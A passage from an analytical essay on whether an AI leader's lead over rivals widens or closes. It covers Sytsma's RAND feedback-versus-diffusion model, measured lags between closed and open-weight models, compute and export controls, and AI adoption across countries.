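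The follower may be able to use the leader's AI to catch up. The economist Parker Whitfill points out that if OpenAI used each model to train the next, up to GPT-8, a competitor with access to GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 and skip most of the cost of the earlier steps. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best models for internal use and selling weaker ones. In the model of competition in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the longer a firm's public releases lag behind its internal progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond. But withholding models reduces revenue and does not stop theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that thieves could erase much of a lead without stealing the model itself. It adds that an intelligence explosion increases the risk that the leader loses control of its own AI, in which case the leader would also lose its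 advantage.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment*, the American AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The companies allegedly did this for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If the accusation is accurate, followers can already collect a leader's results far faster than human spies could.

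Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in chip export controls. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with the companies it wants to restrict. If progress were ten times as fast as in the industrial era, that lead would equal 10 to 20 years of industrial-era progress, less than the 30 years Kokotajlo thought would be enough. If progress were a hundred times as fast, the lead would equal 100 to 200 years.

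Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how soon the physical economy would accelerate. Davidson expects rapid software progress to fizzle out eventually, after which followers would soon have equally good AI. If factories and robots still had years of fast growth ahead, followers could use that AI to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the two accelerations to overlap, so that a leader with a six-month head start in AI would have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity by the time its rivals' AI was as good.

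## When feedback outweighs diffusion

A leader in AI can pull further ahead through the ordinary economy as well as through faster research. It earns more, spends some of the income on chips, deploys more AI and learns from using it. Meanwhile, the follower gains by imitating the leader. Sytsma's RAND model, published in February 2026, combines these forces in one set of equations to show when feedback is stronger than diffusion.

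If feedback outweighs diffusion, the leader may have a decisive economic advantage, a lead that keeps widening and that the follower cannot feasibly reverse in time. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it is only a lead in resources, which may or may not bring political control. It may not be permanent, because the conditions behind it can change. The leader doesn't have to start with more than half of world output, as in Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world.

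### Four gaps and three equations

The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc. The technology gap, Δx, measures how much more a unit of labour produces in the leading bloc, whether a human or an AI supplies it. The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much more labour per person the leader gets by putting AI to work. The hardware gap, Δh, covers the chips, data centres and power that AI needs, and the capital gap, Δκ, covers all other machines and buildings. All four are logarithms of ratios. Three equations describe how the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware change:

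dΔx/dt = λxΔx + β min(Δz, Δh) + φ

dΔz/dt = λzΔz + ρΔx − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0) + ξ

dΔh/dt = λhΔh + μΔy + ψ

The rates λx, λz and λh have the opposite sign to λ in the gap equation. A negative value means the gap closes on its own.

In the technology equation, β measures learning by doing. Using AI generates data and experience that help improve it. A bloc learns only from AI it runs, so β multiplies the deployment gap or the hardware gap, whichever is smaller.

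In the deployment equation, ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. The τ term slows deployment when the leader's deployment advantage exceeds its hardware advantage, because the supply of chips limits how much AI can run.

In the hardware equation, μ measures how strongly a lead in income per person, Δy, turns into a lead in hardware. If μ is 0.05 and the leader's income per person is 2.7 times the follower's (Δy = 1), reinvestment adds 0.05 a year to the hardware gap, which raises the ratio of the leader's hardware to the follower's by about 5 percent a year.

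The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They widen the gaps for 3 to 24 months and then fade. After that, only feedback and diffusion affect the gaps, since the model has no random shocks.

How quickly these gaps show up in income depends on how fast capital adjusts. If investors supply capital as soon as it becomes productive, the income gap is Δx + Δz, or Δx + Δh when hardware is scarce. If capital adjusts slowly, part of the income gap comes later. Suppose technology and deployment together make the leader twice as productive, and capital's share of income is 0.3, the share Sytsma assumes. The leader's income is at first 1.6 times the follower's and approaches twice the follower's as savings build up. If capital wears out at 10 percent a year, the income ratio covers half the remaining distance in about ten years.

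### Three routes to a self-reinforcing gap

The simplest way for the gap to widen is through technology that improves itself, which means that λx is above 0. The leader's better AI then speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. In the model, any positive λx widens the gap, however fast the gaps in deployment and hardware close.

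The gap can also widen while technology diffuses, that is, while λx is negative. One way is a flywheel between deployment and learning, in which better technology leads to wider use and wider use improves the technology. If hardware is plentiful, the gap widens when

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the feedback, and the right side is the strength of diffusion. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|, because at that size better technology widens the deployment gap exactly as fast as the follower closes it. Each unit of deployment gap can sustain a technology gap of β/|λx|. If the product of these two ratios is more than 1, the initial technology gap leads to a deployment gap that can sustain a larger technology gap, so the gap grows.

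When hardware is scarce, demand for AI does not lead to more use, and the loop runs through income instead. Higher income pays for more hardware, which lets the leader run more AI, learn more from it and earn more again. The gap widens when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The reinvestment rate μ also appears on the right because hardware raises income, which helps pay for more hardware. This partly offsets the natural closing of the hardware gap. A shortage of chips therefore slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the follower earns too little to build its own supply. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

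In both the flywheel and the hardware moat, each gap would close if it were the only one, but the gaps widen because each one adds to another. Slow capital delays the effect on income but changes neither condition.

### Four example cases

Sytsma illustrates the model with four cases that all begin with the same six-month head start. The last column of the table gives the rate at which the gap eventually grows or shrinks, calculated from the equations with fast capital.

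| Example | λx | βρ against λxλz (hardware plentiful) | βμ against λx(λh + μ) (hardware scarce) | Long-run growth of the gap, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | −22% |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.010 against 0.015 | −2% |
| Flywheel | −0.20 | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | +15% |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | 0.01 against −0.01 | 0.015 against 0.005 | +14% |

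In the scaling wall case, AI stops improving much with scale, feedback is weak, and the gap halves about every three years.

In the flywheel case, technology, deployment and hardware all diffuse quickly, and AI is no more productive than a human worker. But learning is so strong that βρ is 20 times λxλz. With unlimited hardware, the gap would double every year. But the leader's deployment soon outgrows its hardware, which slows the gap's growth to about 15 percent a year. That is still fast, because the gap is measured as a logarithm, and doubling it squares the ratio. A 2-to-1 lead becomes 4-to-1 in under five years, 16-to-1 in nine and about 250-to-1 in fourteen.

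The stable gap would also diverge if hardware were plentiful, since 0.08 is well above 0.0225. But hardware is scarce, and reinvestment is too weak to compensate (0.010 against 0.015), so the gap shrinks. It takes about 32 years to halve, and someone who watched for only 20 years could easily mistake it for a permanent lead. The case is also close to the threshold. If β and μ were both a fifth higher, the comparison would be 0.0144 against 0.0135, and the gap would grow.

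### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each value at random from a range. The range for λz comes from the spread of smartphones, and the range for λh from the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from roughly the share of world output now spent on cloud computing to a wartime level of 10 percent. There are no data for β and ρ, so Sytsma let both vary from 0 to 1.

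| Head start | Converged | Diverged but stayed below 100-to-1 | Reached 100-to-1 within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

These figures average the runs with fast and slow capital. About a fifth of all runs converged, and about half reached a 100-fold gap in income. At that gap, if the leader and follower have equal populations, a leader that spends 10 percent of its income on hardware spends ten times the follower's entire income.

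A longer head start made divergence more severe but hardly changed how often it occurred. The head start determines how large the gap is when feedback takes over. Whether the gap then grows or shrinks depends on the strength of feedback and diffusion, which the head start does not affect.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-to-1, 96 percent had self-improving technology. Another 80 reached that ratio through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone. In a summary of the results, Sytsma gives a median time of about 10 years with self-improving technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improving technology took only three years.

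The flywheel was rare because of hardware limits rather than weak learning. Given the ranges Sytsma used, about 86 percent of the runs with a negative λx should meet the flywheel condition, and all of these would have diverged with unlimited hardware. Only about 44 percent did. In the rest, hardware shortages limited deployment, and reinvestment was too weak to overcome them.

### What a late response achieves

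Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which weakens learning and reinvestment and makes the gaps in technology and hardware close faster. Containment limits where the leader can sell its AI, for instance through technical standards and government purchasing rules in other countries. The table shows the share of runs that would have reached 100-to-1 without a response but no longer did so by year 20.

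| Policy, starting at 5-to-1 | Runs with self-improving technology | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The flywheel example shows why denial often works when technology does not improve itself. Medium denial cuts the growth of the gap from 15 percent a year to between 5 and 6 percent, and strong denial cuts it to less than 1 percent. The gap would take about 7 years to grow from 5-to-1 to 100-to-1 without a response, 19 years with medium denial, and well over a century with strong denial.

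Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06 against self-improving technology. That makes a rate of 0.05 negative but has little effect on a rate of 0.3. Where strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. This failure is partly due to Sytsma's choice of numbers, because a policy that lowered λx by 0.2 would have stopped many more of these leaders.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-improving technology, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early and 12 percent of the time if it began at 5-to-1. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points and the strength of denial made a large difference.

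In the equations, no gap is too large to reverse. A policy strong enough to make the gap shrink at 2-to-1 would also make it shrink at 50-to-1, though parity would take longer to reach. The model assumes that every response is free and equally strong however poor the follower has become. In reality, a follower that waits may no longer be able to afford the policy. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would also struggle to cut the leader off from chips unless it controlled an important part of the supply chain.

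### How likely is self-improving technology?

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology is self-improving from the start in over 60 percent of the runs. About 78 percent of those runs reached 100-to-1, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Someone who accepted all the other ranges but gave self-improvement only a 10 percent chance would expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time, rather than the roughly 50 percent seen across all runs. Because the shares depend on the range chosen for λx, they are not forecasts, and Sytsma does not present them as such.

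The upper limit of 0.50 relies on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which argues that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it has to grow. Sytsma interprets this work as implying that software progress is currently equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, a gain of three times the current rate. Half of that gain is assumed to count towards technology in general, and a quarter of that half to stay with the leader. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5.

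That number is the amount by which the logarithm of the ratio grows each year while only the leader has automated research, whereas the model's λx is a growth rate that multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader is 2.7 times as advanced as the follower. A λx of 0.5 therefore makes the gap grow too slowly when the lead is smaller than that and too fast when it is larger.

There is some evidence on whether AI already improves itself this strongly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. The index measures AI capability by combining many tests into one score.

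Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9 percent. Engineers at Anthropic said that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the effect was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. The engineers probably overstated their gain, so the true average may be lower. But the effect of each point seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

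Their calculation leaves out the income that AI earns, which can pay for more computing power and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic feedback together with technological feedback. In the model, growth becomes explosive if their combined effect outweighs diminishing returns to research, so feedback loops that are too weak on their own may be strong enough together. In a simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

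Even when progress is accelerating, λx is positive for a gap between two blocs only if the leader's self-improvement is faster than diffusion, and theft could make diffusion very fast. *Against racing to AGI* argues that current security cannot stop states from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A follower with stolen weights could close much of the technology gap at once, but it would still need the skill to improve the model and the hardware to run it.

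*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a follower that starts six months behind a leader that has stopped. The follower needs 12 months to catch up. It initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, but this help fades as it gets closer. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The numbers are illustrative, but they support Sytsma's view that a lead in hardware can outlast a lead in technology.

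Self-improvement may also have little effect on income. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at research on algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming much better at most other work. The leader would then be far ahead in its laboratories but not in its wider economy.

### What counts as divergence

More than a quarter of all runs diverged without the gap reaching 100-to-1, and in these the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. Sytsma counts them as decisive economic advantages because the gap was still growing. But Sytsma's definition also requires that the follower be unable to restore the balance in time, and a 1.3-to-1 gap after 20 years is weak evidence of that.

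The largest gaps are also doubtful because the model holds all its rates constant. If λx is positive and never changes, the gap grows forever. Sytsma notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but remain finite. The Nelson–Phelps model has this property, since a follower that is further behind has more to copy.

Suppose self-improvement widens a technology gap g by 0.3g a year, while the follower copies at the Nelson–Phelps rate c. The gap stops growing when

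0.3g = c(e^g − 1)

With c = 0.05, this happens at about 18-to-1, close to the income gap between the United States and India in 1950. With c = 0.01, it happens at about 150-to-1. Catching up could also weaken as the gap widens, and then the gap would have no such limit. This happens in the theory of convergence clubs, where countries that fall too far behind lose the ability to use new technology.

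### If AI cannot replace everyone

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour in every task, works reliably and stays under control. A bloc can therefore keep raising its output by adding more AI. If AI already supplies nine times as much labour as people do, doubling the amount of AI raises total labour by 90 percent.

The gain is much smaller if some tasks still need people. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is infinite in Sytsma's main model. If it were 0.5, the same doubling would raise effective labour by only about 5 percent, because human labour would be the bottleneck. A large lead in deployment would then bring only a small lead in income.

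An appendix to the RAND report relaxes the assumption and concludes that a decisive economic advantage is still possible. But it considers only elasticities above 1, where AI can still replace people fairly easily, so it does not cover the case in which a shortage of people holds back both blocs.

### Alliances, outside money and force

The model has no third countries, so the follower cannot find allies or buy chips from a neutral supplier. It also ignores differences in population, because Δy is income per person. A poorer follower with many more people could match the leader's total spending on hardware.

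Companies also don't have to pay for hardware out of income. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance most of their spending with outside investment. A government could also pay for a follower's data centres for strategic reasons, even if they lost money. Outside investment and government funding would both weaken the link between income and hardware that the hardware moat depends on.

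A follower that expects to fall ever further behind also has a reason to use force while it still can. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the basic game each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. The prospect of powerful new weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry even less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers, such as the misuse of AI or a loss of control over it. In Sytsma's equations, an attack on the leader's data centres would directly reduce the hardware gap, however much feedback had widened it.

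The two sides might instead agree to hold back. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which Sytsma co-wrote, each state can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Restraint can last if each side can check on the other, which first requires governments to monitor their own AI industries. But the threat of punishment weakens as human-level AI appears to get closer, because less time remains to punish a cheat before the race ends.

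## Gaps between AI developers and between countries in 2025 and 2026

Sytsma had to guess how strong feedback in AI will be, but analysts can already measure some of the gaps that feedback would affect. AI developers differ in capability, meaning what their best models can do. Countries also differ in computing power, meaning the chips that train and run the models, and in how widely people and firms use AI. A country can be a few months behind in capability but much further behind in computing power or use.

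Most measurements of capability compare closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and most of the best open ones are Chinese, so the comparison also roughly measures the gap between the two countries, though Amazon has released an open model and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

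### From scores to months

A ten-point difference on a benchmark means little by itself, so analysts convert it into a clock-time lead, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open model to when the open model's weights were published. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

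By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the previous 29 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a follower releases a better model, so a single reading depends heavily on its date. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI reduced this problem by repeating the calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Epoch treated an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model's lead was statistically significant. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

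### Has the lag shrunk?

Epoch previously estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The lag has therefore either stayed the same or grown slightly.

Other series seem to contradict each other, mostly because they start at different times. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap about a month after V3, in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. A trend line therefore slopes down if it starts with V3 but up if it starts with R1.

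Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post from June 2026, projected from a falling trend line that open models' lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days that day. The post also gave a reason to doubt the projection, since the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months for the whole period. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but on most other benchmarks it had grown slightly.

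Cybersecurity is a partial exception. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 6–10 months through most of 2025, and that the lag then narrowed to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of 6–7 months, and a similar lag in reasoning about how to assemble furniture.

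| What the analysts measured | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General capability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
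| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |

Overall, the lag seems to have held steady. This fits the model of a fixed delay behind a moving frontier better than the gap equation, in which the follower would have drawn steadily closer. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

### What the scores leave out

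Raschka counts only models the public can use, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model, judging by figures it published on how well its models predict text, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If a leader's best private model is two months ahead of its best public one, a rival whose model is three months behind the leader's public model is really five months behind.

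Followers also hold models back. The Japanese site @IT's article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally lengthened. A developer can use its own model during that delay, so measuring its lag by when the weights are released overstates how far behind it is.

Test scores can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and came third on a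 widely used independent index. In September it came tenth on an index of more practical work, according to @IT, though newer competitors may explain some of the difference. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly worse than the strongest closed American models.

If a follower trains its models on answers from the leader's models, as American companies and officials allege, a short lag is partly a result of the leader selling access. It doesn't show that the follower could keep up if the leader stopped selling it.

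### The same lag, a larger gap

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of this, perhaps 80 percent, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not.

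The size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives only 1.4. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone are also compatible with one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace.

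If the leader does speed up and the lag in months stays the same, the gap in capability grows, as in the earlier comparison of leads in ideas and leads in time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes the calculation possible. It uses METR's data on task length, meaning how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, and open models follow 4.4 months later. The lag is therefore worth 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 doublings, and the leader's tasks are

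2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

times as long. If closed models improved twice as fast, they would double every 2.75 months. The same lag would then be worth 1.6 doublings, or a ratio of 3-to-1. At METR's lower figure of 1.4 times the old pace, the ratio would be 2.2-to-1. To keep it at 1.74 when the leader's pace doubles, followers would have to cut their lag to 2.2 months.

Mozilla also estimates that open models double their task length every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. If closed models really doubled every 2.75 months, the gap would widen instead. (Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.)

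### Computing power

Chinese developers have stayed close in capability while using much less computing power per model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. A follower probably needs less computing power because it can use newer methods and skip experiments that the leader has already done.

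The gap in money is about as wide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* puts private investment in AI in 2024 at more than $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. This money pays for salaries and buildings as well as chips, so the nearly twelvefold American lead over China does not measure the gap in chips. The figures also leave out spending by the Chinese government, an estimated $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia dominates the market for them.

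Chips matter even after a follower has the model. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A country with few chips can download a near-frontier model the day it is released but run very few copies. In Sytsma's model, that would limit its deployment and what it learns from it.

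### Diffusion as a policy choice

How fast followers catch up depends partly on what leaders let them have. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Earlier controls let Chinese developers rent chips abroad that they could not import.

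Limits on copying are harder to enforce. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and suggested sanctions or a ban on American companies using Chinese models, @IT reports. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restricting open models, and by the end of that week 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it. Washington then debated a ban and decided against it. A ban would have taken customers away from Chinese developers but would not have stopped them from copying. Developers who want to stop distillation rely mainly on their terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights.

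Leading developers can also withhold information about how they work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said full disclosure risked giving others a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

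The Nelson–Phelps model of catching up gives a rough idea of how much such measures could matter. Suppose followers only copy and the gap has settled at Mozilla's figures. The copying rate c is then about 2 per year, so a follower would halve its distance from the frontier every four months if the frontier stood still. The table shows the effect of changing first the frontier's speed and then the copying rate.

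| Scenario | Leader's task length relative to the follower's | Lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| As Mozilla measured it | 1.7-to-1 | 4.4 |
| Frontier moves twice as fast | 2.5-to-1 | 3.6 |
| Copying is half as fast | 2.5-to-1 | 7.2 |
| Both | 4-to-1 | 5.5 |

A faster frontier and slower copying widen the gap equally, but they move the lag in opposite directions. The American lead could therefore be growing even when reports put China only three and a half months behind. The numbers are only illustrative, because followers also innovate, and controls may push them to innovate more. Followers may also retaliate. Nvidia depends on China for critical minerals, and the American and Chinese governments already use export controls as leverage against each other.

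### Use across countries and firms

The United States has the best AI models but ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's AI Diffusion Report, which the Council on Foreign Relations summarises. The report estimates that 16.3 percent of people worldwide used generative AI in that period. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which had both invested heavily in fast internet and digital training, were near the top. As is usual with new technologies, rich countries used AI more intensively than poor ones.

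Global use rose slowly, from 15.1 percent in the first half of the year. On a logistic curve, that increase gives a k of about 0.18 per year, close to the median of 0.16 for all technologies and below the 0.26 typical of digital ones. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 24 years. But use reached 15 percent less than three years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so growth has not followed a single logistic curve. Two half-years are also too few to show where it is heading.

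The Microsoft figure also counts people who use AI once in six months the same as those who use it all day. A European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand firms in late 2025 found that 27 percent did not use AI, 33 percent used it infrequently, 31 percent moderately and 7 percent significantly. Larger firms used it more. Respondents most often named a lack of AI skills as the main obstacle, the kind that Ding's theory of diffusion through ordinary engineers would predict.

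How much a country loses by falling behind in using AI is still disputed. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. In late 2025 Anthropic estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity over a decade. If a country didn't use AI at all, rivals that did would gain a productivity lead of less than 1 percent over the decade by Acemoglu's estimate and about 20 percent by Anthropic's. Acemoglu's estimate predates most of the models discussed here, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high estimate because it sells AI.

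Which country's models people use most depends on the market. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, Chinese developers' models accounted for 73 percent of tokens (small units of text) in the latest week measured in early December 2026, and American ones for 19 percent. But American models had 81 percent of the app download market in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Cheap models attract bulk work, which raises their share of tokens more than their share of revenue. Closed models took 96 percent of the revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. More large companies have also adopted closed AI (73 percent) than open models (57 percent), according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

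### How much a short record can settle

Epoch's two estimates rule out the most extreme views, at least for public models. The gap was 7 points in the earlier estimate and 8 in the later one, which has a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. The midpoints of the periods the estimates cover are about 1.8 years apart. Over that time, the gap would have fallen to 2 points if it had halved every year, or risen to 24 if it had doubled every year.

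Two years of data cannot distinguish slow convergence from slow divergence. In that time, a gap of 7 points would shrink to 6.5 if it closed by 4 percent a year, the average rate that Comin and colleagues found for older technologies, and would reach 7.7 if it grew by 5 percent a year. That difference would be too small to detect, since Epoch's choice of statistical rule alone changes the lag from four months to six. After fifty years, though, the shrinking gap would be less than 1 point and the growing one about 85.

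The record also comes from a period when leading developers sold access to most of their best models and human researchers still directed AI research. If leaders start keeping their best models to themselves, or AI takes over most of the research, the lags of 2023 to 2026 may be a poor guide to later ones.

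## When random events fade and when they divide paths for good

Wars, inventions and the deaths of rulers repeatedly shift the power gap between rivals. How long each event matters depends on how the gap develops afterwards, and on whether a temporary lead lets one rival make a permanent change.

### What a gap does with its shocks

Adding a steady stream of random shocks to the gap equation gives

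dg = −λg dt + σ dW

Here dW is pure noise, and σ is the typical size of one year's shocks. With σ = 0.2, shocks typically change the ratio between the two sides by about a fifth in a year.

If λ is positive, the shocks and the closing of the gap eventually balance. Each year the shocks add σ² to the variance, which is the square of the typical gap, while the closing removes 2λ times the variance. The two cancel when the variance is σ²/(2λ), so the typical gap settles at

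σ/√(2λ)

With λ = 0.14, that is 0.2/√0.28 = 0.38, or about 1.5-to-1. (The slightly different formula near the start applies to shocks that arrive once a year.) Bigger leads occur, but they soon shrink. If the shocks follow a bell curve, one side is more than twice as strong as the other about 7 percent of the time and more than four times as strong in about one year out of 4,000. Real wars are probably more extreme than a bell curve implies.

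If λ = 0, nothing pulls the gap back, and its typical size is σ√t, which grows without limit but more and more slowly. If the gap is self-reinforcing, as in Sytsma's model when feedback outweighs diffusion, an early shock grows exponentially. The table compares the three cases with σ = 0.2. The typical gaps are for rivals that start level.

| What the gap does | Typical gap after 10 years | Typical gap after 50 years | Chance that a side starting 2-to-1 ahead leads after 50 years | Same chance after 1,000 years |
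|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes by 14% a year | 1.4-to-1 | 1.5-to-1 | 50% | 50% |
| Neither closes nor grows | 1.9-to-1 | 4.1-to-1 | 69% | 54% |
| Grows by 5% a year | 2.3-to-1 | 2,200-to-1 | 86% | 86% |

In the middle row, the effect of a shock never fades, but the combined effect of later shocks eventually outweighs it. The side that starts ahead keeps its full advantage on average, but after a thousand years its chance of leading is only slightly better than even. Tarsney mentions a similar case, in which the quality of a society's moral values moves up and down at random. Moving the society up one step raises its expected position by one step at every later date, but doesn't keep it above any particular level.

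In the bottom row, timing matters most. A shock in year 20 has 20 fewer years to grow than one at the start, so it affects the outcome only about a third as much. The first seven years account for half of the variance in the eventual outcome, and the first twenty account for 86 percent. The 2,200-to-1 gap is unrealistic because no rate stays constant that long, but random shocks determine the winner long before the gap gets that large.

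### Arthur's competing technologies

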